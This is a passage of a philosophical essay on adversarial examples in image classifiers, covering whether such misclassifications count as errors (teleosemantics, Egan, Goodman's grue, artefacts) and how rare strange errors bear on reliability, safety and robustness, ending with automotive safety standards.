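Karen Neander's theory implies the opposite, that the frog represents the pellet correctly. Evolution can select a visual system only for sensitivities it has, and a frog's eyes do not respond to nutritional value. The signal therefore means "something small, dark and moving", which the pellet is. A frog would misrepresent something only in stranger cases, for example if brain damage made it snap at the experimenter's hand.

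An example from Fred Dretske is even closer to an adversarial attack. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into oxygen-free mud, away from the oxygen-rich water that would kill them. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into that water, where they die. The tiny magnets are wrong in this case if their function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but right if it is to indicate the local magnetic field.

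Dretske at first concluded that a creature's internal state is definitely about the mud, and not the magnetic field, only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect the mud. A classifier fails that test if its weights stay fixed after training and it gets information only from pixel values. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the test also seems to rule out misrepresentation by inborn senses, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

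### Training as selection

Networks did not evolve, but most teleological theories accept other sources of function. Landau and Keren recommend Nicholas Shea's version, on which functions can also come from learning and design. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as a kind of artificial selection that keeps the weights that reduce the loss. It notes one important difference, which is that mutations are random, whereas training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This only slightly weakens the comparison, because the effect on the loss still explains why the weights are as they are, and does so more directly than an effect on fitness explains an evolved trait.

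It is harder to say what training selected the weights *for*. Suppose every panda picture in a training set contains a faint pattern P, and no other picture does. A network trained on this set learns to output "panda" exactly when P is present. An attacker can then stop the network from outputting "panda" for a picture of a panda by erasing P, or make it output "panda" for a picture of a gibbon by adding P. Whether the network is right in these cases depends on what its output "panda" means.

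| What the output means | Training pictures | Panda without P | Gibbon with P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | All right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Pattern P | All right | Right | Right |
| Panda or pattern P | All right | Wrong | Right |
| Panda with pattern P | All right | Right | Wrong |

Training cannot distinguish these meanings, because the loss and every gradient step are the same for all four. More pictures of the same kind wouldn't help. Fodor made this objection about the frog. If all the flies in its pond are small, dark and moving, and nothing else in the pond is, we can equally well say that evolution selected the frog's detector for finding flies or for finding small, dark, moving things.

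However, a network's history includes its labellers as well as its pictures. They wrote "panda" because they saw a panda, and would have done so even if P had been missing. Training favoured P because it was a sign of pandas, and not the reverse. Neander uses a similar asymmetry to explain why we see a chair and not the light it reflects. Our visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the chair. Millikan's question about use also favours the ordinary meaning, because braking when the light blinks serves its purpose only if there is a stop sign.

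Not every teleological theory leads to that conclusion. If P is all the network is sensitive to, Neander's argument about the frog's eyes suggests that the network's internal state means some visible pattern, not an animal. But the user doesn't see the internal state. The network's last layer produces a list of scores, and engineers have attached an English word to each. The word "gibbon" on the screen means gibbon whatever the network is responding to, so it can be wrong, just as a thermometer marked in degrees Celsius gives a wrong reading if it is responding to sunlight on the bulb.

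The mathematical definition of an adversarial example takes the same approach. Petersen and Zech judge the trained classifier against a separate "ground-truth classifier", which represents how people would sort the pictures, so the definition doesn't use the property S.

### Explaining the error without pandas

Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, holds that explaining what a system does never requires saying which things in the world it represents. *Troubles with mathematical contents* (Facchin, 2024) describes Egan's view that an explanation needs only the mathematical function the system computes and some facts about its surroundings. The retina, for instance, computes a function that smooths out small differences in light. Because neighbouring cells usually receive about the same amount of light, this makes sharp changes stand out. Saying that the retina represents edges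 is convenient, but on Egan's account it is only a "gloss" on the explanation. A classifier computes a function from one list of numbers to another, and saying that its output represents a panda would also be a gloss.

Facchin uses adversarial errors as a counterexample to the claim that the mathematics a system computes explains its failures. If that claim were true, the failures should vary with the mathematics. When someone's motor system calculates too long a movement towards a cup, for example, the hand overshoots, and a longer calculated movement makes it overshoot further. But networks with different layers and weights often give an altered picture the same wrong label, so the same error occurs despite different mathematics. Researchers also knew which functions these networks computed, yet adversarial examples surprised them. Facchin adds that the explanations by Ilyas and colleagues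 and by Zhou and Firestone refer to features of objects and to what things look like, which are the contents that Egan calls a gloss.

These arguments don't refute Egan. The surprise shows only that nobody had worked out what the functions would do with such inputs. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which changes will produce "gibbon" without knowing what a gibbon is. If two networks give an altered picture the same wrong label, their functions from pictures to labels agree on that picture, however much their weights differ. Some attacks, like Nakkiran's, work on only one network, so those errors vary with the weights.

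Whoever is right, the network's arithmetic contains no mistake, so anyone who calls "gibbon" an error has to mention pandas, whether as part of the explanation or as a gloss. The wider dispute continues. Egan restated her account in a book of lectures, *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), which Orlandi recommends as essential reading in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (2026). *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* (2025), however, argues that content does explain things in some parts of neuroscience.

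### Green, grue and the altered panda

Buckner connects adversarial examples with Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green before some time *t* or blue after it. If *t* lies in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. They therefore support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", though these predict different colours after *t*. Everyone expects green, but it is hard to say what justifies this.

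"Grue" may seem artificial because its definition mentions a time, but "green" would seem artificial for the same reason to people who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before *t* or green after it). They would have to define green as "grue before *t*, but bleen afterwards". Goodman concluded, pessimistically, that the only reason to prefer "green" is that it is entrenched in our habits of classifying things.

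W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped those habits. Our ancestors survived partly by noticing similarities that were useful for prediction, which gives us some reason to trust the similarities that strike us as natural. Buckner observes that the patterns behind adversarial examples are not natural in this sense, because such an attack changes the network's answer but not ours. But Quine expected mature sciences to abandon our inborn sense of similarity piece by piece and keep whatever properties gave the best-confirmed results. By that standard, a pattern no person can see could still be a proper subject for science.

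Buckner offers two examples. Many animals have four kinds of colour receptor, where most people have three, so birds can see real colour contrasts in plumage that looks dull to us. The second example is more speculative. In its first protein-folding competition, the AlphaFold network beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins, possibly by using patterns spread over the whole molecule that people cannot grasp. Buckner later argues in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021) that networks may be classifying adversarial examples correctly, and that critics tend to compare machines with an inflated idea of human abilities.

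Goodman's riddle helps to excuse the network for learning the wrong thing. The training pictures fit "panda" and "pattern P" equally well, and the network has no evolutionary history to favour one over the other. But that doesn't make its answer right. If emeralds first examined after *t* are green, people who predicted grue will be wrong about every one of them, even though all the earlier evidence fitted their hypothesis. Similarly, an attack produces a picture on which "panda" and "pattern P" disagree.

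### Lens flares and other artefacts

Early critics took the fragile patterns for noise, and defenders such as Ilyas and colleagues replied that they are real patterns in the data. Buckner adds a third possibility, that some are artefacts, meaning systematic, repeatable patterns that arise when an instrument or a way of processing data interacts with the world. This differs from the discussion of malfunction, where "artefact" meant a manufactured object.

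A lens flare in a photograph is an artefact. It carries information about the light source's position and brightness, but its shape and colour come as much from the lens as from the light, and nothing in the scene looks like it. Buckner's most personal example is a migraine aura, a jagged shimmer across the field of vision, set off by sunlight flickering through the trees of a forest in Germany. During his stay there it happened nowhere else, so the aura was a perfect sign that he was cycling through that forest on a sunny day, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

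The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical case. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves, which works badly where the signal jumps. Take a signal that switches between −1 and 1. The approximation with *N* waves is

(4/π) · [sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + … + (sin (2N−1)x)/(2N−1)]

With five waves, the sum overshoots and peaks at 1.18, 5% of a cycle after the jump. Adding waves moves the peak closer to the jump but doesn't remove the overshoot. With 125 waves, the peak is still 1.18, but it comes 0.2% of a cycle after the jump. The overshoot therefore locates the jump very well but is a poor measure of the signal's height. Buckner imagines engineers applying the method to the electrical signal of a heart. The overshoot might help them to time the beats, but they could make serious mistakes if they used its height to set the voltage of a pacemaker.

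Whether we call something an artefact can therefore depend on our purpose. Film-makers sometimes add lens flares deliberately, and those flares are part of the picture. For the same reason, Buckner leaves open whether all the patterns behind adversarial examples are artefacts. Some may be, and others may be real patterns that only a machine can detect.

If P is an artefact, the defence of the network is much weaker, because the network would be right about something its own processing helped to produce. It would be like a viewer who mistakes a lens flare for a lamp but describes its colour accurately.

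### What a theory of artefacts would have to deliver

Buckner wants to classify the features that networks learn in order to tell artefacts from real patterns. The classification would first separate features that predict the labels from those that don't. It would then separate the predictive features that people can understand from those they can't, and divide the ones they can't understand into artefacts and real patterns. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) makes a start by describing two types. An "ensemble" combines many weak features that are useful only together. A "containment" mixes a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one, as if a network added a meaningless speckle to its measure of the dark patches round a panda's eyes. Buckner suggests that science might keep ensembles but should treat containments as unwanted artefacts, since the robust feature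 alone would predict at least as well.

A theory would also have to specify which data, network designs and training settings produce each type. Researchers have done this for one artefact, the faint chequerboard that early image generators left on their pictures. They traced it to the step size of one operation and its interaction with the data, and could then predict and reduce the pattern.

Another test is to look for the same feature with very different methods, as sociologists do when they have no fully trustworthy survey. A feature that several methods find is less likely to be an artefact of one of them. The evidence so far is mixed, because attacks transfer well between networks that learn from labels but poorly to networks that learn in other ways. Agreement between networks can also mislead. Landau and Keren describe a study of earlier reports that large networks come to organise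 information alike. Larger networks offer more chances for accidental matches, and many of the reported similarities disappeared when the researchers corrected for this.

In the longer version of the argument, Buckner adds a test by intervention. Taking medicine for the migraine aura would change nothing in the forest. But if chemists could use a pattern that a network found in proteins to make a protein fold in a chosen way, this would be strong evidence that the pattern was not a mere artefact. For classifiers, the test weakens the defence, because adding P to a file does not change the animal that was photographed.

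### A network that could never be wrong

The claim that the network correctly tracks its own property risks making error impossible. Every classifier, however bad, accepts some pictures and rejects the rest. If the property it tracks is membership in the set it accepts, then it is right about every picture, and its errors on ordinary test photographs disappear along with the adversarial ones. A network with random weights would be as accurate as a trained one, and training would only replace one perfectly tracked property with another. By the same reasoning, a kitchen scale that reads 100 grams too high would accurately measure weight plus 100 grams.

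Defenders can reply that S is the pattern that training rewarded because it predicted the labels, not just whatever the network accepts. The network can then be wrong by its own standard, for instance when it calls static a panda and the static lacks the pattern. This reply is reasonable, but it needs evidence in each case. Someone must identify the pattern without relying on the network's answer to the disputed picture, and no such pattern exists when an attack exploits an accident of one network's weights. Where the pattern does exist, the network has responded to it correctly and still given the wrong answer about the panda. This task mismatch is still a failure. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes such a mismatch without treating it as an excuse. In its example, people think they have trained a machine to recognise birds, but it has learned "a squiggly alien set" of images that leaves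 out many obvious birds.

They can also reply that people may be missing something. Buckner points out that nobody yet knows the right answers at the frontier of science, and that there is usually no fact about what an artificially generated picture really shows. This is a good argument for images that a computer made from nothing, but a weaker one for the panda, which began as a photograph of an animal. Even a real pattern that only machines can detect would not make "gibbon" correct. If someone painted a bird to copy the plumage of another species, using colours that only birds can see, other birds would see the colours accurately and still be wrong about the species, because the paint would have broken the link between colour and species. An attacker who alters pixel values similarly breaks the link between the pattern and the animal in the photograph.

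A more radical reply is to deny that the network's states mean anything. The network would then have nothing to be right or wrong about, and its output would only be evidence, the way smoke is evidence of fire. This avoids the disjunction problem, but it doesn't help a supplier much. Buyers pay for a light that they can treat as a sign of stop signs, and someone can make it unreliable with tape. Cappelen and Dever suspect that a full account of when such evidence is reliable would come very close to a theory of content.

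## Decide whether rare, strange errors lower reliability

According to process reliabilism, a theory that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, even a plain mistake like labeling the altered panda "gibbon" is hardly a reason to doubt the network's other labels if such mistakes occur once in a million pictures. On this theory, a belief is justified if the process that produced it has a high probability of producing true beliefs. For a user who believes whatever a classifier outputs, that probability equals the classifier's accuracy over the relevant situations, as Vandenburgh notes in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023). An error that occurs once in a million pictures lowers the accuracy by 0.0001 percentage points, whether the wrong label is "gibbon" or "power drill".

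But a high success rate can mean very little. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is right about 98% of them. Tests can also miss rare errors. If 10,000 test pictures reveal no error of a certain kind, such errors could still occur in up to about 3 of every 10,000 new pictures (at 95% confidence). Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, add that the usual statistical guarantees hold only if the developers did not use the test pictures to choose the network, and only for new pictures from the same distribution. So a reliabilist still has to decide which situations are relevant.

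### One label, several processes

Any belief comes from several types of process at once, because we can describe how it formed more or less specifically. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of someone who believes there is a computer in front of them. The belief comes from visual perception, from visual perception in good conditions, and from visual perception in good conditions at this very place and time. These processes can differ in reliability, and the generality problem is to say which one's reliability determines whether the belief is justified.

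Suppose attackers have altered one in 100 uploads to a website, and the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench correctly labels a photograph of a ship uploaded there. The photograph is unaltered, but half of the uploads from the same account are altered.

| The user's process | Share of true beliefs |
|---|---|
| Believing the network about any upload | 93.8% |
| Believing it about unaltered uploads | 94.8% |
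| Believing it about uploads from this account | 47.4% |
| Believing it about this very picture | 100% |

All four rows describe the same event. The supplier can honestly quote the second figure and a critic can quote the third, so they can disagree about whether there is a reliability gap while agreeing on the facts.

The philosopher James Beebe proposed a statistical rule for making the choice. Under this rule, we take the broadest process within which no further factor changes the probability of a true belief. On the website, alteration changes that probability, so we have to separate altered uploads from the rest. Blur and unusual angles change it too, so we have to keep dividing. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013) proves that Beebe's rule either gives no definite answer or makes reliability equivalent to truth. In the second case, every group contains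 only right labels or only wrong ones, so a network would be reliable about a picture exactly when it labeled the picture correctly.

Grouping cases by what the user can tell apart is more useful. A user who sees only the label acts the same way whether or not someone altered the picture, so 93.8% is the right figure for that user. If the website also shows the account's history, the user should switch to 47.4%. The supplier may need more specific figures, because it can run software that detects some attacks.

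Grote and colleagues describe another proposal: measure reliability only over circumstances similar to the actual one, using a range large enough that success within it is no accident. This proposal is ambiguous for adversarial examples. If we choose pictures at random from those within 8/255 of the ship, an ordinary network will label almost all of them correctly, yet an attacker can nearly always find one that it labels wrongly. Whether the network is locally reliable therefore depends on whether we measure the proportion of nearby pictures it mislabels or check whether it mislabels any.

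### Roger and the hippopotamus

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, thought that the kind of error matters as well as the number. *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023) recounts an example from one of his talks. Roger looks at pictures and names what they show. He is nearly always right about cubes, but now and then he calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys suggested that such a mistake would undermine our confidence that Roger's beliefs about cubes are well justified.

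Rathkopf and Heinrichs apply the point to a disagreement about a cancer patient. An oncologist who is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 judges the patient eligible for chemotherapy, while a program that is right in 990 judges her ineligible. A reliabilist has to say that the program's judgement is better justified. They reply that the two figures measure how often each errs, but not what the errors are like. We can usually ignore this with human experts, because we make the same kinds of mistake ourselves and know roughly what to expect, but we have no such background knowledge about a network.

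They define a strange error by two properties:

1. *Subtlety.* The error results from a change to the input that people do not notice or that seems irrelevant to the task.
2. *Radicality.* The error would strike people as radically incorrect if they knew the right answer.

Labelling a photograph of bananas "power drill" after a tiny change to the image has both properties. Rathkopf and Heinrichs also count the panda labelled "gibbon" as a famous case, though that mistake is less radical because both animals are furry mammals. Strange errors can also occur without an attacker. Vandenburgh mentions networks that mistake dough for a jigsaw puzzle.

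The cancer example does not support their conclusion well. They themselves doubt that a mistake can be radical when there are only two possible answers, and here the only answers are "eligible" and "not eligible". The two figures also tell us more than they allow. Suppose the oncologist and the program judged the same 1,000 patients, and both were wrong about b of them. They disagreed whenever exactly one of them was wrong, so the program was right in this share of their disagreements:

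(50 − b) / (60 − 2b)

The program made only ten errors, so b is between 0 and 10. If b = 0, the program was right in 50 of 60 disagreements, or 83%. If b = 10, it was right in all 40. So in a disagreement over a patient about whom we know nothing else, the odds are at least five to one that the program is right, however strange its errors are. Those odds no longer apply if we learn something that makes the record a poor guide to this patient, such as that her scan came from a new type of machine.

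Some errors also do more harm than others. If each of the program's ten errors did ten times as much harm as one of the oncologist's fifty, the program would do twice as much harm overall. But stranger errors aren't always more harmful. Rathkopf and Heinrichs give the example of a program that diagnoses a brain tumour as meningitis. This error is dangerous partly because it is believable, whereas no doctor would act on a diagnosis of "hippopotamus". When a person checks the labels, the strangest errors are the easiest to catch.

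Strange errors are a reason for caution in two other ways. First, people can often recognise the cases that a human expert will find hard and ask for a second opinion, but they can't do this when the error depends on a change nobody notices. Second, a strange error is evidence about how the classifier works. If Roger calls a cube a hippopotamus, he probably isn't recognising cubes by their shape as we supposed, so his record with these pictures is a weaker guide to how he will do with others.

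Both reasons are ultimately about how often a classifier errs and how much harm its errors do. A strange error suggests that the classifier may fail more often in untested conditions, or that the usual safeguards will miss its failures. Someone who already knew how often each classifier would err on every relevant kind of input, and how much harm each error would do, would have no further reason to prefer one whose errors seem more human.

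Humphreys proposed a stricter standard: a classifier that computes a function g is reliable only if, for every input X, the output g(X) is within some limit δ of an accurate description of X. Scientists in the field would set the distances by how similar they judge the labels to be, so "hippopotamus" would be much further from "cube" than "box" is. Rathkopf and Heinrichs see two difficulties. Nobody can be certain that a classifier meets the limit, because tests cover only a sample of inputs. And if the limit did rule out many classifiers, we would probably discard some accurate ones and keep others whose errors are less strange but more frequent.

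The first difficulty is worse for image classifiers, because we already know that undefended networks break the limit. Attackers can make them give almost any label to almost any photograph. The rule would exclude all of these networks, including those that nobody will ever attack, unless we also restricted the inputs it applies to.

Vandenburgh doubts that strange errors are special to machines. Someone who mistakes a painted barn front for a barn also makes an error that seems strange, given what the two objects are made of. On this view, how much such errors matter depends only on how likely we are to encounter them. This is mostly right, but it overlooks the practical problem that people have little idea what fools a network, whereas they know what fools other people and can watch for it.

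### Safety, sensitivity and adherence

Vandenburgh still thinks a success rate is not enough, but for a different reason. On this view, we should trust a classifier only if we are in a position to *know* that its outputs are correct, and a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge. Suppose a clock stopped at 8:14, and someone looks at it at 8:14 the next day. Their belief about the time is justified, because clocks are usually right, but it isn't knowledge, because it is true only by luck.

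A classifier can be right by luck too. Vandenburgh describes a program that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Its developers took the positive and negative training images from different collections, and the program learned to respond partly to the space above the patient's shoulders. Even if the program is usually right, it may be right because of how a patient happened to stand.

Many philosophers rule out such luck with a safety condition, which requires that the belief could not easily have been false. Robert Nozick proposed two other conditions, now called sensitivity and adherence. Suppose a network correctly labels an unaltered photograph "panda". Let w′ be another way things could have gone.

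- *Safety.* In every nearby w′ in which the network outputs "panda", the picture shows a panda.
- *Sensitivity.* In the nearest w′ in which the picture does not show a panda, the network does not output "panda".
- *Adherence.* In every nearby w′ in which the picture shows a panda, the network outputs "panda".

An altered version of the photograph still shows a panda, but the classifier labels it "gibbon". This error is relevant to only one of the three conditions, though people often take it as a reason to distrust the original label.

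| What could have happened instead | Safety of "panda" | Sensitivity of "panda" | Adherence of "panda" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The altered twin, a panda labelled "gibbon" | Unaffected | Unaffected | Fails if the twin is nearby |
| An altered gibbon labelled "panda" | Fails if this is nearby | Fails if this is the nearest case without a panda | Unaffected |

The twin can make the label "gibbon" unsafe on other pictures, since a picture with that label could easily have been an altered panda. It cannot make "panda" unsafe, because the network does not output "panda" for it. A user deciding whether to believe "panda" should therefore worry about other animals that attackers can disguise as pandas. The twin is a problem for a user who wants to find every panda, because the network misses it.

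The difference matters in practice for the stop-sign detector. Suppose people have put stickers on many of the signs along a road, and the stickers can make the detector miss a sign but can't make it detect one that isn't there. The driver can still know that there is a stop sign when the light blinks, but can't know that there is none when the light stays off, even at crossings that have no stop sign.

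Safety and sensitivity differ when the nearest case without a panda is far-fetched. Suppose a camera sits in a sealed enclosure that holds only pandas, with at least one always in view. The network would receive a picture without a panda only if someone replaced the camera's file with an altered picture of a gibbon, which is unlikely. The label "panda" is safe because that replacement is a remote possibility. But if the altered picture would fool the network, the label is not sensitive, because sensitivity depends on the nearest case without a panda, however remote.

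A classifier can also be safe while relying somewhat on irrelevant features. In one of Vandenburgh's examples, a program must report whether x is 0 or 1, and it also receives an irrelevant value y, which is either 0 or 1. It computes z = x + 0.3xy and reports 1 if z is above 0.5. The value of y affects the calculation but never changes the answer, so every answer is safe. Likewise, a network that uses patterns people cannot see can still be safe. It is unsafe if the pattern could easily have occurred without the object.

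### When an attacked picture is nearby

All this depends on what "nearby" means. A possibility is nearby if little in the world would have had to be different for it to happen, however much the pixel values differ. In one of Vandenburgh's examples, a patient stands a few centimetres further to the left for an X-ray. Most of the pixel values change, but very little else does. In the other, someone breaks into the hospital's records and makes a healthy patient's X-ray identical to that of a patient with Covid-19. The two images do not differ at all, but a great deal else would have had to happen.

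By this reasoning, the altered panda is usually a remote possibility, even though its pixel values are close to the original's, because someone would have to want to fool the network and have access to the file. Vandenburgh suggests that, among the situations in which a classifier gives a certain output, the nearby ones are those whose probability exceeds some threshold. Suppose a program correctly reports Covid-19 in 100 patients but also reports it in everyone with SARS, a related disease. In a hospital with one SARS patient, about 1% of its Covid-19 reports are wrong. In a hospital with 50, a third are wrong. If the threshold is 5%, all the reports are safe in the first hospital and none are safe in the second, including those about patients who have Covid-19.

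Vandenburgh concludes that safety requires a classifier to resist only the attacks that are likely enough where people use it. Someone could fool zoo visitors too, by dressing up mules as zebras, but visitors to an ordinary zoo still know that they are looking at zebras. The owner of a network can sometimes keep attackers away from its inputs instead of retraining it. Vandenburgh makes an exception for systems whose inputs nobody can secure and whose attackers are skilled, such as systems that detect automated accounts on social media.

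This is a sensible result, and it explains how a classifier can become untrustworthy without any change to its weights. If someone publishes an easy attack and people start to use it, labels that users could rely on last month may no longer be safe. But the threshold brings back the generality problem, because someone has to decide how to group the errors, just as someone had to decide how to describe the process. Suppose attackers use 20 different tricks, each of which accounts for 0.5% of the pictures labelled "panda". With a threshold of 1%, none of the tricks counts as nearby, so the label counts as safe even though it is wrong one time in ten. If we group the tricks together as "adversarial examples", their probability is 10% and the label is unsafe.

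### Robustness as a separate virtue

Engineers usually describe resistance to attack as robustness, not as safety in the philosophers' sense. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, observe that the word has many uses and propose a definition with four parts:

- the *target*, T, which is what should stay stable, such as a network's accuracy
- the *modifier*, M, which is what changes, such as the kind of pictures that the network receives
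- the *domain*, D, which is the set of changes that matter
- the *tolerance*, α, which is how much the target may change

The target is robust if, for every change m in the domain D,

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

Here d measures how far the target moves, and do(M = m) means that someone sets the modifier to m. Suppose the target is accuracy and the domain is changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. For the best defended network on RobustBench, measured accuracy falls by 19.97 points, from 93.68% to 73.71%. The network narrowly counts as robust if we tolerate a loss of 20 points, but not if we tolerate a loss of 10. A claim that a network is robust is incomplete unless it states the domain and tolerance.

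A robust network can be useless, because the formula requires only that accuracy stay stable, even if it is low. Freiesleben and Grote therefore recommend asking about robustness only when a network already does well on data like its training data.

They argue that robustness differs from accuracy on new data, because good accuracy on the training distribution guarantees nothing once conditions change. It also differs from an estimate of uncertainty, which gives less weight to unlikely conditions. Robustness gives every condition in the domain the same weight, so a single unlikely case can make a classifier non-robust.

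The difference between reliability and robustness explains much of the disagreement about rare errors. An error that occurs once in a million pictures hardly changes a network's success rate, but it can make the network fail a robustness requirement. Suppose one car starts on 99 mornings out of 100 and fails only in hard frost, while another starts on 95 mornings out of 100 in any weather. Where frost is rare, the first car is more reliable, but the second is more robust to frost and would suit a mountain rescue team better.

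Even if an adversarial error is a failure of robustness, whether it matters depends on the domain someone chooses. Freiesleben and Grote say that including all possible changes in the domain makes little sense, since every network does badly under some of them. They would choose the domain and the tolerance to suit the use. Attacks matter for self-driving cars but not for a scientist who uses a network to estimate how a virus spreads, and a program that supports medical decisions needs a smaller tolerance than one that filters out emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

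### Four principles that cannot all hold

Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that it is too demanding to require a trustworthy classifier never to change its answer within some fixed distance of any picture, reasonable as that may seem. The simplest version assumes that continuous changes can turn any realistic image into any other while passing only through realistic images. Small steps then connect any two images, as in the fade from cat to dog. A classifier that keeps its answer "2" within a fixed distance of every image it labels "2" can't change that answer at any of these steps, so it must label either all images "2" or none.

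The main result does not need the assumption about continuous changes. Hornischer calls anything a classifier does with an input a behaviour, such as outputting "2". A behaviour is *robust* on an input if the classifier also shows it on all relevantly similar inputs. The result uses four principles:

1. *Factivity.* If a classifier robustly shows a behaviour on an input, it shows that behaviour on that input.
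2. *Robustness.* Whenever a classifier shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly.
3. *Countermodels.* If a classifier does not always show a trustworthy behaviour, there is some input on which it robustly fails to show it. A clearly written 7, for example, should robustly fail to get the label "2".
4. *Moore-closure.* If outputting "2" is trustworthy, it is also trustworthy that nobody can trick the classifier into outputting "2" by slightly changing an input to which it gives another label. The name comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore.

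Together these principles imply that, if a classifier shows a trustworthy behaviour on any input similar to a given one, it shows that behaviour on all of them. There can then be no boundary between the images that get the label "2" and those that do not. The proof adapts an argument by the logician Frederic Fitch, who showed that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known. It runs as follows:

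1. Suppose there is such a boundary. Then there is an image that the classifier does not label "2", although it labels a similar image "2". On that image, someone can trick it.
2. By Moore-closure, resistance to this trick is itself a trustworthy behaviour, and the classifier does not always show it.
3. By Countermodels, there is an image s on which the classifier robustly lacks this resistance. On s and on every image similar to s, it does not output "2", but someone can trick it into doing so.
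4. To trick it on s, someone needs an image similar to s that it labels "2". Step 3 rules this out, so there is no boundary.

Which principle we should give up depends on how we define robustness. If we define it using a fixed distance, all four principles hold, and the result is harmless only if images with different labels lie in well-separated groups. Photographs in general do not lie in such groups.

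Hornischer also considers letting the distance shrink as an image approaches the boundary. The Countermodels argument then fails and boundaries are possible, but the requirement becomes too weak. Nearly every neural network computes a continuous function, so if it outputs "stop sign" whenever its score is above 0.9, a small enough change to the image will always leave the score above 0.9. Every such network therefore counts as robust, however badly it was trained, even if the distance is too small for a computer to represent.

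Under a third, probabilistic definition, a behaviour is robust on an input if the classifier shows it on more than a set share, such as 70%, of nearby inputs drawn at random, with closer inputs more likely to be drawn. The four principles still cannot all hold without trivial results, even with a weaker form of Factivity, but there are non-trivial cases if we give up Countermodels. Hornischer finds this definition promising, but it would not exclude adversarial examples. A network can classify nearly all noisy copies of a photograph correctly and still fail on a much smaller change that an attacker has chosen.

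Another option is to drop the principle of Robustness and require correct answers instead of unchanging ones. Hornischer compares this principle to the safety condition, but safety is less demanding, since it allows a classifier to change its answer as long as its nearby answers of "2" are correct. A classifier might output "2" for clear 2s and "cannot tell" for doubtful ones. Somewhere a tiny change will switch it from one answer to the other, which violates Robustness, but neither answer is wrong. The result therefore does not show that trustworthy classifiers are impossible. It also doesn't make the error on the panda acceptable, since the panda is not a doubtful case.

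### More than a success rate

Reliabilists can answer many of these worries by asking for more evidence than a test score. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, calls this approach computational reliabilism. On this view, we are justified in believing a program's output if and only if it comes from a reliable system. A system is reliable if it gives true or scientifically valid outputs most of the time. Three kinds of indicator provide evidence of reliability: the program's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and the social processes by which a research community comes to accept it. None of these requires understanding the network's internal calculations.

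Durán's main example is a network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to tell whether people were criminals from photographs of their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, which Durán reads as about 95% correct. To check that it had not just memorised the pictures, Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels. Its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had apparently found a real difference between the two sets of photographs.

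Durán still judges the network unreliable and denies that its success rate gives its outputs any scientific value. The Ptolemaic model of the planets made accurate predictions even though it was wrong about how they move, and developers can reach a high score by choosing suitable data and settings. In the terms used for adversarial examples, this looks like a task mismatch, though one that can be seen without an attack or a strange error. The network separated two collections of photographs, which does not show that it can recognise a criminal.

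An earlier version of the approach listed four safeguards: formal checks and validation, robustness tests, a history of successful use, and expert knowledge. Grote and colleagues note that these are good practices that do not follow from one theory. Formal guarantees are hard to get for deep networks. The last two safeguards depend on the field already having settled standards for using such programs, but the arrival of machine learning often unsettles those standards. For instance, people disagree about how much judges should rely on a program's estimate of someone's risk of reoffending.

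Durán's definition also does little more than Goldman's to settle how much rare errors lower reliability. A system that is right "most of the time" can have any number of adversarial examples, and there is no rule for weighing a worst-case accuracy of 0% against years of successful use. The indicators are most helpful as evidence about conditions that a test did not cover. Before relying on the program that is right in 990 cases out of 1,000, a hospital should find out whether those patients resembled its own, whether the scans came from similar machines, who could alter a file before the program reads it, and whether doctors found the ten cases it got wrong easy to judge.

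## Give the verdict in practice: safety engineering, security and law

Car makers, security teams and regulators have rules for categorizing errors like these, though most of the rules were written for other kinds of fault. These groups seldom use terms such as "reliability gap", but they make similar distinctions because an error's category determines who has to fix it.

### Broken parts and insufficient designs

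Car makers divide safety problems between two international standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning behaviour, in which an electrical or electronic system fails or acts against its design intent. The cause may be a hardware fault, such as a memory error that changes some of a network's weights, or a development mistake, such as a programmer listing two labels in the wrong order. ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed. For example, a car may fail to brake when low sun dazzles its camera, even though nothing is broken and the program has no bug.

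This second kind of weakness is called a "functional insufficiency". It is either a gap in the specification or a limit on the system's performance. It causes no harm until a triggering condition, such as low sun, activates it.

When a network misreads a stop sign with stickers on it, the error normally falls under ISO 21448, with the stickers as the triggering condition. This holds even for the earlier detector that was required to find 95% of such signs but found only 20%. That was a malfunction in this reference's sense, but many safety engineers would call it a performance insufficiency and keep "malfunction" for faults. Either way, the car does not meet a requirement and its maker has to act.

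Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They try to reduce the known hazards and find the unknown ones. Adversarial attacks help find unknown hazards and show how bad an error can be, but they don't show how often it will occur.

The standard leaves out cybersecurity threats, which car makers handle under another standard, ISO/SAE 21434. The same stickers can therefore fall under different standards depending on whether a music fan or an attacker put them on the sign. The camera has to work in both cases, but a company that sends every sticker problem to its security team may fail to test the camera on signs with ordinary stickers.

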